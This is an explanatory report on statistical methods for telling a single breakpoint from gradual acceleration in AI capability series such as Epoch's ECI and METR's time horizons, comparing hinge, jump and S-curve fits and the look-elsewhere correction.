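# Detecting gradual rather than abrupt acceleration in AI capability time series

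## Capability series and what it means for them to accelerate

A capability series is a sequence of scores for AI models, ordered by release date. Researchers use these series to measure how fast AI is improving and to project the trend forward, and they have begun to ask whether the pace is rising. The question matters largely because AI systems could take over the work of AI research, with each generation helping to build a better one and capabilities climbing faster and faster. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) proposed watching a capability series for signs of this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a paper from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. Researchers usually look for a speed-up by fitting two straight lines that meet at one date. A speed-up that builds over months or years has no single date when the pace changes, so it is harder to find and to distinguish from other things.

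### One scale from many benchmarks

Capability series are built from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks on which a model scores between 0% and 100%. A benchmark can't separate models that are all weak enough to score 0%, or models that are all strong enough to score close to 100%. Differences in score reflect differences in ability only between those extremes, and models cross that range quickly. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* puts the time until a benchmark saturates at one to three years, so no single benchmark can support a trend line over, say, five years.

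Ho and colleagues got around this by joining benchmarks through the models they have in common. Suppose models A and B both have scores on an easy test, and B and C both have scores on a hard one. B's two results show how much harder the second test is, and with that A and C become comparable, although they have no test in common. The equation behind the joining is

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α the benchmark's slope. The sigmoid σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1 and passes one half at x = 0, so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

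The slope determines how fast the score changes around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4 on Epoch's current scale. A model's capability has to rise by about 35 points for its expected score to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, a coding benchmark with a slope of 0.08, but by only about 13 points on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a slope of 0.21. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models of nearly equal ability, and it saturates sooner.

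Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The fit doesn't use release dates or training compute, so the equation has no built-in trend over time. The equation also doesn't fix the scale. Adding ten to every capability C and difficulty D leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling every C and D while halving every slope α. Ho and colleagues therefore fix the scale by assigning WinoGrande, an easy test of common-sense language understanding, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

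The public version of the measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which drew on 41 benchmarks when Epoch AI wrote its *Overview* of the index. The ECI sets its scale by fixing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. Epoch has since kept the same equation but replaced the original fitting procedure with a Bayesian one, which gives a range of plausible values for each score. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* dates the report on that change to November 2026.

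Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the ECI scale as linear, meaning that ten points should represent the same improvement at 100 as at 140. Any claim that progress in ECI points got faster depends on this assumption, which can be disputed. A single score also averages over fields that may progress at different speeds. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI model that topped the index in September 2026, scored 166 overall, 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering.

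### Time horizons and the logarithm

The other commonly used series is the time horizon, a measure from METR, which evaluates AI models. It is the length of tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the tasks take skilled people. If a model succeeds half the time on tasks that take skilled people an hour, its 50% time horizon is one hour.

In the METR results that accompany Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, time horizons rise from 0.04 minutes (about two seconds) for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. On a linear axis, every model from before 2024 would lie almost flat along the bottom, since the best of them reached less than nine minutes. The plot would appear to show a sudden surge whether or not progress had sped up.

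Analysts therefore plot the logarithm. If the horizon H doubles every T years, starting from H₀, then

H = H₀ × 2^(t/T), and so ln H = ln H₀ + (ln 2 / T) × t

The second expression is a straight line in t with slope 0.693/T. A doubling time of seven months gives a slope of 1.19 log units per year, and one of four months gives 2.08. Steady doubling counts as steady progress, even though each year adds more minutes than the year before. The time horizon accelerates, in the sense used here, only if the doubling time shrinks. A series is superexponential if it grows faster than any fixed doubling time allows, which makes its logarithm curve upward.

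The two measures correlate fairly well. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line between their capability scores and the logarithm of the time horizon and got an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit. According to Epoch AI's FAQ, a five-point gain in the ECI corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon when the index launched. This is a reason to treat an ECI score and the logarithm of a time horizon as the same kind of quantity when studying their shape over time.

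### Growth rate, acceleration and four shapes

The score at time t is y(t). The growth rate is the slope of the series, or its first derivative y′(t), measured in points or log units per year. Acceleration means that the growth rate is increasing, so the second derivative is positive, y″(t) > 0. Most of the argument about the recent record involves four simple shapes.

| Shape | Formula | Growth rate | Where the acceleration lies |
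|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | y = a + bt | b throughout | nowhere |
| Level shift | y = a + bt, plus d from date τ onward | b on both sides of τ | nowhere; the score jumps once |
| Hinge | y = a + bt + c × max(0, t − τ) | b before τ, b + c after | all of it at τ |
| Smooth curve (a quadratic) | y = a + bt + ct² | b + 2ct | spread evenly, 2c at every moment |

The date τ in the hinge is the breakpoint. A level shift is easy to mistake for acceleration. Suppose a new technique lifts every model by six points as companies adopt it over half a year. The frontier rises steeply for those months and then returns to its old pace. An analyst who measures the growth rate during those months and projects it forward will overestimate later growth.

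The hinge and the smooth curve both describe real acceleration, but the hinge implies that progress will continue at its new, faster rate, while the curve implies that it will keep speeding up. Suppose an invented series starts at 120 points. In the hinge version, it grows by 8 points a year for two years and by 15 a year after that. In the smooth version, the growth rate starts at 4.5 points a year and rises steadily by 3.5 every year. Both versions reach 136 after two years and 166 after four. After six years, the hinge reaches 196 and the curve 210, a gap about as large as a full year of growth at the hinge's faster rate.

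A series can also jump and change its growth rate at the same time. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits eight candidate shapes to each series, including a pair of unconnected lines that allows for this combination. The others include a straight line, hinges, quadratics and a hyperbola, y = a + b/(t₀ − t), which goes to infinity at the finite date t₀.

### What frontier data look like

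Most analyses use only the frontier, the models that beat every earlier release, and so discard nearly all of the data. In Epoch AI's analysis of the four years to December 2025, only 17 of 149 models were on the frontier. Epoch AI's table of September 2026 lists 23 models that set a record within their own group, 13 of them reasoning models (models that generate a long working-out before they answer) and 10 of them older-style models. Five of the older-style models came out when a reasoning model already had a higher score, so only 18 of the 23 set overall records. The case for or against a gradual acceleration therefore rests on about two dozen data points at most.

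The scores are also unevenly spaced in time. The longest gap among those 18 records is 352 days, between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, and the score rose by only 0.3 points over that period. The shortest gap is 16 days, in April 2025. Only three of the 18 records date from before May 2024, so any estimate of the earlier, slower growth rate from this table relies on very little data.

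The scores are uncertain. In the Epoch AI table, GPT-4's 90% interval runs from 120.8 to 130.1, which includes the central score of every record-holder up to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. Later intervals are narrower, but the one for Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, is still more than six points wide. The two anchor models have no interval because their scores are fixed by definition.

A running maximum of such scores can never fall, and it favors overestimates. A model joins the frontier when its estimated score beats all earlier estimates, so a model whose score is too high is more likely to join, and it then keeps later models out until one scores higher. Release habits also affect the fitted trend. If a company releases four small updates instead of one large one, that period may have four points instead of one, which gives it more influence on any fitted line.

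In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI tries to guard against this by building each series in four ways. The first is the ordinary list of records, and the second uses only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two give a value for every day. One carries the last record forward until a new one is set, and the other draws a straight line from each record to the next, so that a burst of releases isn't mistaken for faster progress. Epoch found that its broad conclusions held in all four.

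Scores of older models can also change, because Epoch estimates all models and benchmarks jointly. A new benchmark can shift the score of a model whose own results haven't changed, and Epoch keeps adding benchmarks. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced seven additions to the index in July 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152.0 in Epoch's analysis of data to December 2025 and 153.3 in the September 2026 table, and its score is 155 on the undated model page, Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2*. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro, released three weeks earlier, went from 154.0 to 153.1 and then 153, so it fell from above GPT-5.2 to below it. Some of that drift probably comes from changes in Epoch's method rather than from new results, but either way, which models count as the frontier depends partly on when the analyst downloads the data.

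### Fitting a shape and comparing shapes

Analysts mostly use least squares to fit any of the four shapes. For each model, they square the gap between the observed score and the curve, then choose the version of the curve that makes the sum of these squares smallest. Squaring gives large misses extra weight, so a single odd score near either end of the series can tilt a line noticeably.

A more flexible curve will nearly always have a smaller total, because it has more ways to bend towards the points. AIC and BIC (the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria) correct for this. Leaving out constants that are the same for every curve, and writing RSS for the sum of squares, n for the number of points and k for the number of fitted parameters, the usual least-squares versions are

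AIC = n × ln(RSS/n) + 2k

BIC = n × ln(RSS/n) + k × ln n

Lower values are better for both AIC and BIC. A straight line has two parameters, and a hinge has four: a starting level, two growth rates and the breakpoint. With 17 points, the hinge has to cut the sum of squares by about 21% to beat the line on AIC and by about 28% to beat it on BIC. A gap of Δ is commonly converted into a ratio of e^(Δ/2), so a gap of 2 corresponds to 2.7 to 1 and a gap of 6 to 20 to 1. These ratios deserve some caution because both formulas, in this form, assume that the errors are independent from one point to the next, and a running maximum of jointly estimated scores doesn't meet that assumption.

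AIC and BIC also rank only the curves that someone has fitted, so a hinge that scores better than a straight line may still score worse than a smooth curve. Epoch AI's analysis of the record to December 2025 compared the hinge only with the line and left smooth exponential growth for later work. The 2025 paper by Ho and colleagues also omitted smooth acceleration, looking for a single breakpoint in both real and simulated scores. Ho and colleagues call their detection method ad hoc and suggest borrowing a more principled one from time-series statistics or from sequential testing, which checks data as they arrive. In its summary of the paper, Epoch AI describes the single breakpoint as a simple scenario and notes that real accelerations "might be more continuous", in which case detecting them would need methods that focus more directly on gradual change.

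## The view that progress sped up at one date in 2024

The simplest account of a speed-up is that AI progress ran at one steady rate until some date and at a faster steady rate afterwards. Epoch AI found such a change in the ECI on April 8, 2024, with the frontier gaining about 8 points a year before that date and about 15 after it. METR's time horizons, which are based on different tasks and scoring methods, also began growing faster in 2024, and Ho and colleagues found a 1.95-fold acceleration in April 2024 on their own version of the capability scale. If this view is right, a forecaster can ignore everything before the spring of 2024 and extend the later line.

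### How Epoch AI found the date

Epoch AI fitted its hinge to the 17 frontier models among the 149 released between December 2021 and December 2025. The public index excludes models from before 2023 and models with fewer than four benchmark scores. For this analysis, Epoch included the older models and required only three scores for them, because there would otherwise have been very little data from before the suspected speed-up. It then re-estimated all the scores. The ranking hardly changed, and the biggest move was Claude 3 Haiku's drop from 97th to 102nd place.

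Epoch then tried 5,000 candidate dates for the break, all between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the dates in the data. This keeps the break away from both ends of the series, where one of the two lines would be fitted to only a point or two. For each candidate date τ, Epoch used ordinary least squares to fit the hinge's starting level, the earlier growth rate and c, the change in the growth rate. It kept the date with the smallest sum of squared errors. An earlier version of the analysis joined the two lines more crudely and gave April 9, so the result doesn't depend much on how the lines are joined.

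To see how uncertain the estimates were, Epoch used a bootstrap. It drew new datasets at random from the original one, allowing the same model to appear more than once, and repeated the whole fit on each. The middle 90% of the results gave these intervals:

| Quantity | Best fit | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate before the break (points a year) | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Growth rate after the break (points a year) | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
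| Later rate divided by earlier rate | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Breakpoint | April 8, 2024 | March 17, 2023 to August 19, 2024 |

The hinge also beat a single straight line on both AIC (43.6 against 48.8) and BIC (47.0 against 50.4). Epoch converts these gaps into odds of 13.5 to 1 and 5.7 to 1 in favor of the hinge. The straight line still fits fairly well. In a refit to the 17 published scores, it accounts for 94% of the variance, against 96.5% for the hinge.

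### How well the data fix the date

The data can't date the breakpoint to an exact day in April. Its bootstrap interval is 17 months long because the hinge fits almost as well with the bend at other dates. The sum of squared errors is 138 with the bend on April 8, 2024, and about 141 with the bend about six weeks earlier, on February 29, or six weeks later, on May 24. A bend on September 12, 2024, the day OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, gives 159, still far below the straight line's 237.

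The earlier growth rate of 8.3 points a year is also less secure than it appears, because it averages a very steep stretch and a rather flat one. Four of the six frontier models from before the break came out within 97 days, between December 2021 and March 2022. In that time the frontier rose from 104.0 (DeepMind's Gopher) to 118.6 (OpenAI's GPT-3.5). It then took almost two years to gain another 8 points and reach 126.6 (Claude 3 Opus), a rate of about 4 points a year.

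Gopher counts as a record only because the dataset starts there, and its low score makes the early line steeper. Without it, the speed-up in 2024 would look larger, which strengthens the case for acceleration. But progress that is fast, then flat, then fast again doesn't look much like a single change from one steady rate to another, and some of the bend in 2024 could be the end of a lull.

The scores from these years are also very uncertain. Gopher's 90% interval runs from 82 to 110 and GPT-3.5's from 104 to 122, and Epoch AI warns readers to be careful with any estimate from before 2023. Epoch AI says leaving out the pre-2023 data doesn't substantially change the conclusions, which is reassuring about the acceleration itself. But without that data, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus are the only frontier models from before April 2024. A straight line fits any two points, so they can't show whether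 progress before the break was steady.

### Testing for a break at a date chosen from the data

The standard way to test whether growth changed on a date chosen in advance is to divide the estimated change in slope by its standard error and look the result up in a table. The table gives the p-value, which is the probability of getting a value at least that large if growth did not change.

Epoch tried thousands of dates and kept the one that fitted best. The best of thousands of dates will usually look like a good fit even in a series with no break, because random noise always produces a slight bend somewhere. Physicists have the same problem, which they call the look-elsewhere effect, when they scan a range of energies for a bump that might be a new particle. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026) describes the general problem as using the same data both to choose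 what to test and to test it.

If the true trend is a straight line, c is zero and τ has no meaning, since a bend of size zero could be anywhere. The usual tables of critical values therefore do not apply, because they depend on theory that assumes every parameter has a true value under the hypothesis being tested. *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 1993) gives this as the reason the tests need different distributions. The statistician Robert Davies had formulated the problem earlier and had derived approximate significance levels for it by 1977, as *The Greedy Bump Bias* (2026) recounts.

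The effect can be large. *Searching for a Break in GNP* (Christiano, 1988) examined claims that the American economy's growth trend had changed at some point after the Second World War. In 158 quarters of data, the strongest candidate was the first quarter of 1950. Its test statistic was 6.14, above the standard 5% threshold of 3.1, so it looked like a clear break.

Christiano then ran the test on 1,000 simulated series with no break. Even for a date fixed in advance in the middle of the series, the correct threshold was 5.5, partly because each quarter's output depends on earlier quarters. When he picked the best date in each simulated series, as a researcher would, the threshold rose to 10.2. The p-value of the 1950 break rose from 0.5% to more than 40%. Anyone who searched for the best date and then used the standard table would have found a "significant" break in at least 98% of the simulated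 series.

Christiano also points out that much of the searching is informal. Researchers look at a plot, or a colleague suggests a date, and nobody can describe that process precisely enough to correct for it. Something similar may have happened here, since METR's researchers had suggested that time horizons sped up in 2024 before Epoch ran its search, as Ho and colleagues mention. But Epoch searched nearly the whole period by an explicit rule, and statisticians can correct for that kind of search.

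The published scores allow a rough correction. At the best date, the change in slope is 3.16 times its standard error. Squaring this gives an F statistic of 10.0, the kind of statistic Christiano used. Andrews (2003), a corrigendum to the earlier paper, tabulates thresholds for this kind of search. If only one coefficient can change, the 5% threshold is about 3.8 for a single date in the middle of the series, but 9.1 for a search that leaves out 10% of the data at each end, as Epoch's did. The 1% threshold for the same search is 12.6. According to the manual for Stata's *estat sbsingle* command, Andrews recommends leaving out 15% when there is no better information. This would lower the 5% threshold to 8.7.

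Epoch's break is therefore significant at the 5% level but not at the 1% level. These thresholds are only a guide, because Andrews derived them for long series and for coefficients that jump, while Epoch's break is a continuous bend in a series of 17 points. *Regression Kink With an Unknown Threshold* (Hansen, 2017) develops tests for this kind of bend.

Davies's method gives a second estimate. Astronomers have used it to check whether the relation between a variable star's period and its brightness has a bend, for instance in *Large Magellanic Cloud Near-Infrared Synoptic Survey. III* (2016). The analyst calculates the test statistic at every candidate date and notes two things: its largest absolute value M, and its total variation V, which adds up all its rises and falls as the candidate date moves from one end of the range to the other. For a change in either direction, the p-value is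 then approximately

p ≈ 2 × [N(−M) + V × e^(−M²/2) / √(8π)]

where N(−M) is the share of a standard normal distribution below −M. The first term is the ordinary p-value for a date fixed in advance. The second term is the price of searching. It grows with V because a statistic that swings up and down a lot gives chance more opportunities to produce a high peak.

For Epoch's 17 points, the statistic starts at about −0.8 for the earliest candidate dates, rises to 3.16 in April 2024 and falls to 0.9 for the latest dates, so V is about 6.2. Accounting for the search over dates raises the p-value from 0.16% to 1.8%. The 1.8% figure relies on the normal distribution, which makes the p-value too low with so few points. Converting the statistic to its small-sample equivalent first gives a p-value closer to 6%. Both figures also assume independent errors, and dependence made a big difference in Christiano's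 data.

The break therefore no longer looks almost certain, but there is still reasonably good evidence that the growth rate changed, whereas the break in GNP vanished.

### The correction for a small sample

AIC needs a correction of its own. It is an approximation for large samples, and with few points it penalizes extra parameters too lightly. The standard remedy adds a term that shrinks as the number of points n grows:

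AICc = AIC + 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1)

With n = 17, the small-sample correction to AIC adds 0.86 to the straight line's score (k = 2) and 3.33 to the hinge's (k = 4). This shrinks the hinge's lead from 5.2 to 2.7 and lowers the odds in its favor from 13.5:1 to about 3.9:1.

The odds fall further if the size of the random error counts as a parameter, as it does in the usual derivation of the correction. The line then has three parameters and the hinge five, the extra penalties become 1.85 and 5.45, and the odds drop to about 2.2 to 1. Someone who initially considered the line and the hinge equally likely would give the hinge a 93% probability using Epoch's published odds, but 69% using these lower odds.

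Even this treats τ as an ordinary parameter, although the search gives it more freedom to fit noise. BIC's odds of 5.7 to 1 depend less on the choice of correction, but BIC is also a large-sample approximation, and it also treats τ this way.

To address the worry about the small sample, Epoch drew 2,000 new sets of frontier points from the original 17, again allowing repeats, and compared the line with the hinge on each. The hinge had the better AIC in 90% of the sets and the better BIC in about 80%, and Epoch concludes that the signal is "fairly robust". A typical set leaves out about six of the 17 models, so the result doesn't depend on one or two unusual scores.

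The resampling doesn't answer the objection, because every draw comes from the same 17 scores. If those scores happen to bend by chance, most of the draws will bend too. Resampling also favors the hinge. A typical draw contains only 11 different AI models, but AIC and BIC count 17 separate observations, so their penalty for the extra parameters is too small. To find out how often a steady trend would produce such a good hinge by chance, Epoch would have to simulate many series with a straight trend and realistic noise, then run the full search on each, as Christiano did. Epoch's write-up doesn't include that test.

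The intervals in the table have a related weakness. Searching for the best-fitting bend tends to select dates where the slopes on either side differ a lot, which moves the estimated ratio away from 1 even when nothing has changed. But this bias can go in either direction, so the consistently steeper later slope is still some evidence of a speed-up.

### What the hinge was compared with

All of these comparisons test the hinge only against a straight line, because Epoch AI left smooth exponential growth for later work. This limitation matters more for the single-break view than any of the corrections above. If the growth rate rose steadily from 2022 to 2025, a straight line would fit badly, and a hinge with its bend somewhere in the middle would fit better. The analyst would then choose the hinge and report a break at that bend, even though there was no abrupt change on that date.

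Andrews shows that tests for a single break have some power against any pattern of changing parameters, including slow drift. A significant result is therefore evidence that the growth rate changed, but not that it changed all at once. The wide interval for the date fits a gradual change at least as well as an abrupt one. Epoch AI's later comparison of eight curves does include smooth ones.

### The METR series and the puzzle of o1-preview

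The second series, METR's time horizons, offers some support, but it is only partly independent because METR and the ECI score many of the same models. Epoch AI looked for a break in the METR series and found a 40% acceleration in October 2024, which would shorten a doubling time of seven months to five. METR's researchers had suggested a bigger change, from seven months to four, which is a 75% acceleration.

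The METR break, in October, comes six months after the ECI break and falls outside the ECI's interval, which ends on August 19. The METR date also varies between analyses. Tomas Korenblit, a data science undergraduate, refitted METR's data and put the break in early 2024, with the slope rising from 0.41 to 3.14, more than a sevenfold increase compared with Epoch's 40%. When he weighted the straight line and the hinge by how well they predicted the data, the hinge got 64% of the weight, which he called "a lean, not a clear win".

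An early date is hard to reconcile with the most popular explanation for the speed-up, the arrival of reasoning models. Epoch AI notes that the speed-up roughly coincides with their arrival. But o1-preview came out on September 12, 2024, five months after the break in the ECI and even longer after the one Korenblit found, so it can't have raised the scores of the models released before it.

Some older-style models seem to be part of the faster trend. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro raised the ECI frontier by 4 points in May 2024. In METR's results, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model, has a horizon of 30 minutes, compared with 22 minutes for o1-preview a month earlier. Both estimates are uncertain enough that the order could be reversed, but o1-preview clearly didn't outperform all the older-style models by a wide margin right away. Developers may have been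 using more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers, before they released anything labeled a reasoning model, which would fit an earlier date for the acceleration.

The early date could also come from the hinge model. Its two lines have to meet, so it can't represent a sudden jump in scores. If reasoning models brought both a jump of d points and a growth rate c points a year higher, the later line, extended backwards, would meet the earlier one d/c years before the jump. On the ECI, the growth rate rose by 7.1 points a year, so a jump of only three points in September 2024 would put the meeting point in April. Testing this explanation requires a model in which the two lines don't have to meet.

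## The view that a new kind of model started its own, steeper trend

Another explanation for the acceleration in 2024 is that reasoning models started a second trend, higher and steeper than the first. This trend began in September 2024 with OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. On this view, non-reasoning models kept improving at their old pace, and the frontier sped up because it moved from the first trend to the second.

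Epoch AI calls this version the "reasoning split". It forecast best on three of the four measures in Epoch's April 2026 comparison. On those three, reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

### The two lines on the ECI

In an update based on scores downloaded on September 1, 2026, Epoch AI puts the growth rate at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the rest. Epoch fits a least-squares line to each group's record-setters, which run from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5 for reasoning models and from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 for the others. It sorts the models by a rough rule that counts every model up to GPT-4.5, in February 2025, as non-reasoning except for seven named ones, and every later model as reasoning.

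A refit to the published scores gives slopes of 14.2 points per year for the reasoning line and 6.4 for the older line. On September 12, 2024, the day o1-mini came out, the reasoning line is at 137.3 and the older line is at 132.6. The jump is 4.7 points, or about nine months of progress at the older rate.

Epoch also estimates a range for the next record by repeating the fit on 500 resampled versions of the ECI, allowing for the usual scatter of models around the line, and taking the middle 90% of the results. For September 2026, the line gives 165 to 166, with a range of roughly 162 to 172. GPT-6 Astra, which Epoch's fit did not include, topped the index that month with 166. The forecast was good, but it is a weak test of the steeper trend because a return to the old rate after June would have given about 164, which is also within the range.

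### How a jump differs from a bend

A hinge keeps its two lines joined. Allowing a jump adds one more term:

y = a + bt before τ

y = a + bt + d + c(t − τ) from τ onward

Setting the jump d to zero gives the hinge, and setting the change in growth rate c to zero gives a pure level shift.

Epoch's version differs slightly from this formula because it sorts models by type, not date. Its two lines overlap from September 2024 to February 2025, and the frontier follows whichever is higher. If reasoning models had always existed, the frontier would be an exact hinge that bends where the lines cross. Extended backward, Epoch's lines cross in early February 2024, seven months before the first reasoning model came out.

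A LessWrong post, *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, fits a hinge to METR's time horizons and finds the bend in February or March 2024. When its author repeatedly removed a random fifth of the data, 95% of the refits put the bend before mid-May. A hinge fitted to a jump in September could well bend that early, which would help explain the early breakpoint. Based on separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, the author favored reasoning as the explanation for the change in trend.

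The frontier scores alone only partly distinguish a jump from a bend. Claude 3.5 Sonnet set a record of 130.0 in June 2024, and o1-mini reached 136.6 twelve weeks later, with no record in between. A sudden jump in September and a steep climb all summer would produce the same two scores. The evidence for a jump comes from the three records set between April and June 2024. The reasoning line, extended backward, passes 3.6 to 4.0 points above them, so a hinge with Epoch's two slopes would miss all three. A hinge that could bend later and rise more steeply would miss them by less.

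Comparing closely related models gives more direct evidence. In July 2025 Alibaba released two versions of Qwen3-235B on the same day. Epoch AI scores the "Thinking" version at 144.8 and the ordinary "Instruct" version at 139.0. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek trained from the same base as DeepSeek-V3, came out 25 days after V3 and scored 6.6 points higher. The reasoning version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored only one point higher than the ordinary version. Reasoning training does seem to raise a model's score by several points in some cases, which is about what a jump of 4.7 would require.

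### How much of the steeper slope comes from reasoning

The change in slope is less certain than the jump. The older line's slope of 6.4 points a year depends heavily on GPT-4, which came out almost a year before the next model on that line. Without GPT-4, the slope for the other nine models is 10.8 points a year. The jump hardly changes, at 4.9 points, but the reasoning line is only 1.3 times as steep as the older one, instead of 2.2 times.

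There is no good reason to exclude GPT-4, but older-style models didn't improve at a steady 6 points a year. Their frontier stayed flat for a year after GPT-4, then rose by about 11 points in the year from February 2024. That period began too early for reasoning models to explain the whole rise.

The word "reasoning" also covers several changes. Epoch AI points out that, within the same few months, developers began using more computing power to run models, did more reinforcement learning, and had models write out their reasoning. A commenter on the LessWrong post notes that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older-style model, was unusually good at software engineering, and that people suspected reinforcement learning was the reason. Model size may have changed too, since The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* suggests that Fable 5, the last model on Epoch's reasoning line, may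 be larger than any earlier public Anthropic model.

Epoch's fourth measure, based on the coding benchmark WeirdML, showed no sign of acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. WeirdML gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on that kind of work. If so, what developers trained their models to do may matter more than whether the models write out their reasoning. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

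Another problem is that the category was chosen in hindsight. In September 2024, a forecaster could not have known that reasoning models would need their own trend line while models that could read images, for example, would not. Once someone had chosen the category, the slope was easier to find. On current scores, the first two reasoning records give a slope of 23 points a year, and the first three, all out by March 2025, give 14.5. The sorting rule was also made in hindsight, and it has some odd results, such as counting the Instruct version of Qwen3-235B as a reasoning model.

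An analyst who can start a new trend line whenever a new kind of model appears can fit almost any series. There are already candidates for a third line. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* asks whether Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was a temporary boost or the start of a faster trend. *Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 Capabilities* reports a later score of 162.0 on Anthropic's own version of the ECI and places it "exactly on the Mythos-era trend line".

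That version isn't directly comparable with the public index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of how Anthropic uses the measure, says that version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that it contains more coding tasks and more tasks in which a model acts on its own. The public index has little need for a third line so far, because the four records from the first half of 2026 all lie within 1.6 points of the reasoning line.

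### The version with two S-curves

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, also separate reasoning from the rest, but they expect both parts to level off. They use the 15 record-setting models in METR's data up to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, from November 2025. Their equation for the 50% time horizon is

h = γ₁ × B(t) × (1 + γ₂ × R(t))

where B is the capability of the base model, R is the contribution of reasoning (zero for models without it), and γ₁ and γ₂ are weights. Both parts follow the S-shaped sigmoid as the release date t advances:

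B(t) = σ(δ₁t + δ₂) and R(t) = σ(θ₁t + θ₂)

Each part grows almost exponentially at first, then slows after the inflection point, where it reaches half its ceiling. Because the parts multiply, their logarithms add. On a log scale, the base part is a nearly straight line that gradually flattens, and reasoning adds a jump followed by further growth that flattens later. This is close to the two-line model, with a limit on each line.

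In the fit, the inflection point for base models falls on November 21, 2024, and the one for reasoning on June 6, 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential trend until about July 3, 2026, and then levels off. Ge and colleagues also fitted a single S-curve to the whole series, without modeling reasoning separately. Its inflection point was June 6, 2025, which had already passed when they wrote the paper.

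They compare the fits by mean squared error in the horizon:

| Curve | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| One S-curve | 27 |
| Base and reasoning, both S-curves | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Base and reasoning, both flexible curves (splines) | 512 |
| Base and reasoning, both exponential | 2,875 |

The S-curves' much lower errors don't come from a fair comparison, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. They fitted the single S-curve to the horizons themselves and the two-part models to success rates on individual tasks, while METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons. The bottom row gives an idea of how much this matters, because the two-part exponential's error is more than eight times that of METR's curve. Setting γ₂ to zero turns the two-part exponential into METR's curve, so the more general model could not have done noticeably worse if both fits had minimized the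 same error.

Squared errors in the raw horizon also give recent models nearly all the weight. A 20% miss on a 150-minute horizon counts about 5,600 times as much as a 20% miss on a two-minute horizon.

To support their model, Ge and colleagues prove that the product of k sigmoids with evenly spaced inflection points grows exponentially at first and eventually levels off. On a log scale, the slope of this product only falls, by about one unit as each sigmoid levels off. The theorem can therefore explain why growth might look exponential for years before it stops, but not why it would speed up. In the fitted model, any speed-up must come from the arrival and growth of the reasoning part.

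Later results rule out the single S-curve. Past its inflection point, a sigmoid has covered more than half the distance to its ceiling, so it can never double. METR measured a time horizon of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and about 17 hours by April 2026, according to Globaia. That is a 3.5-fold increase. METR considers measurements above 16 hours less reliable, but anything much above ten hours would contradict the curve because it would be more than double the Opus 4.5 measurement.

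The two-part model's forecast was also too low. Until July 2026 it followed METR's long-run trend, in which the horizon doubles every seven months. Even starting from Opus 4.5's 289 minutes, that pace gives only about seven and a half hours by April, less than half of what METR measured. Ge and colleagues could refit the model with a later inflection point and a higher ceiling, but a model that must be refitted after every strong release isn't much use for predicting a plateau.

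The leveling-off is harder to check, because METR's tasks no longer measure the best models well. The ECI frontier rose from 162.5 in June 2026 to 166 in September, with no obvious slowdown. That doesn't quite rule out the forecast, because the reasoning part can still double after its inflection point. At Epoch's rough conversion of five ECI points to one doubling, the frontier could reach about 168 under the forecast. Scores well above that would be strong evidence against the plateau as fitted.

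Ge and colleagues present this as a plausible alternative, not a firm forecast. They are right more broadly that a good exponential fit doesn't show that growth will continue, because an S-curve well before its inflection point is almost indistinguishable from an exponential.

### Predictions to the end of 2028

Progress in reasoning models could also slow without reaching a plateau. Popst, commenting on the Alignment Forum, argues that the acceleration may be temporary because companies are expanding costly methods from a very low starting point. They can increase spending on reinforcement learning tenfold while it is a small part of the budget, but not once it is a large part. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* thinks METR's horizons at an 80% success rate already returned to the earlier slope after OpenAI's o3. The ECI does not show such a slowdown so far. Its frontier rose by 13.4 points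 a year from o3 in April 2025 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

The versions give very different results if the fitted rates are projected forward:

| Version | Growth rate (points a year) | ECI frontier at the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| The reasoning line continues | 14.2 | about 198 |
| The older rate returns after GPT-6 Astra | 6.4 | about 181 |
| Both S-curves level off as fitted | falling toward zero | about 168 |

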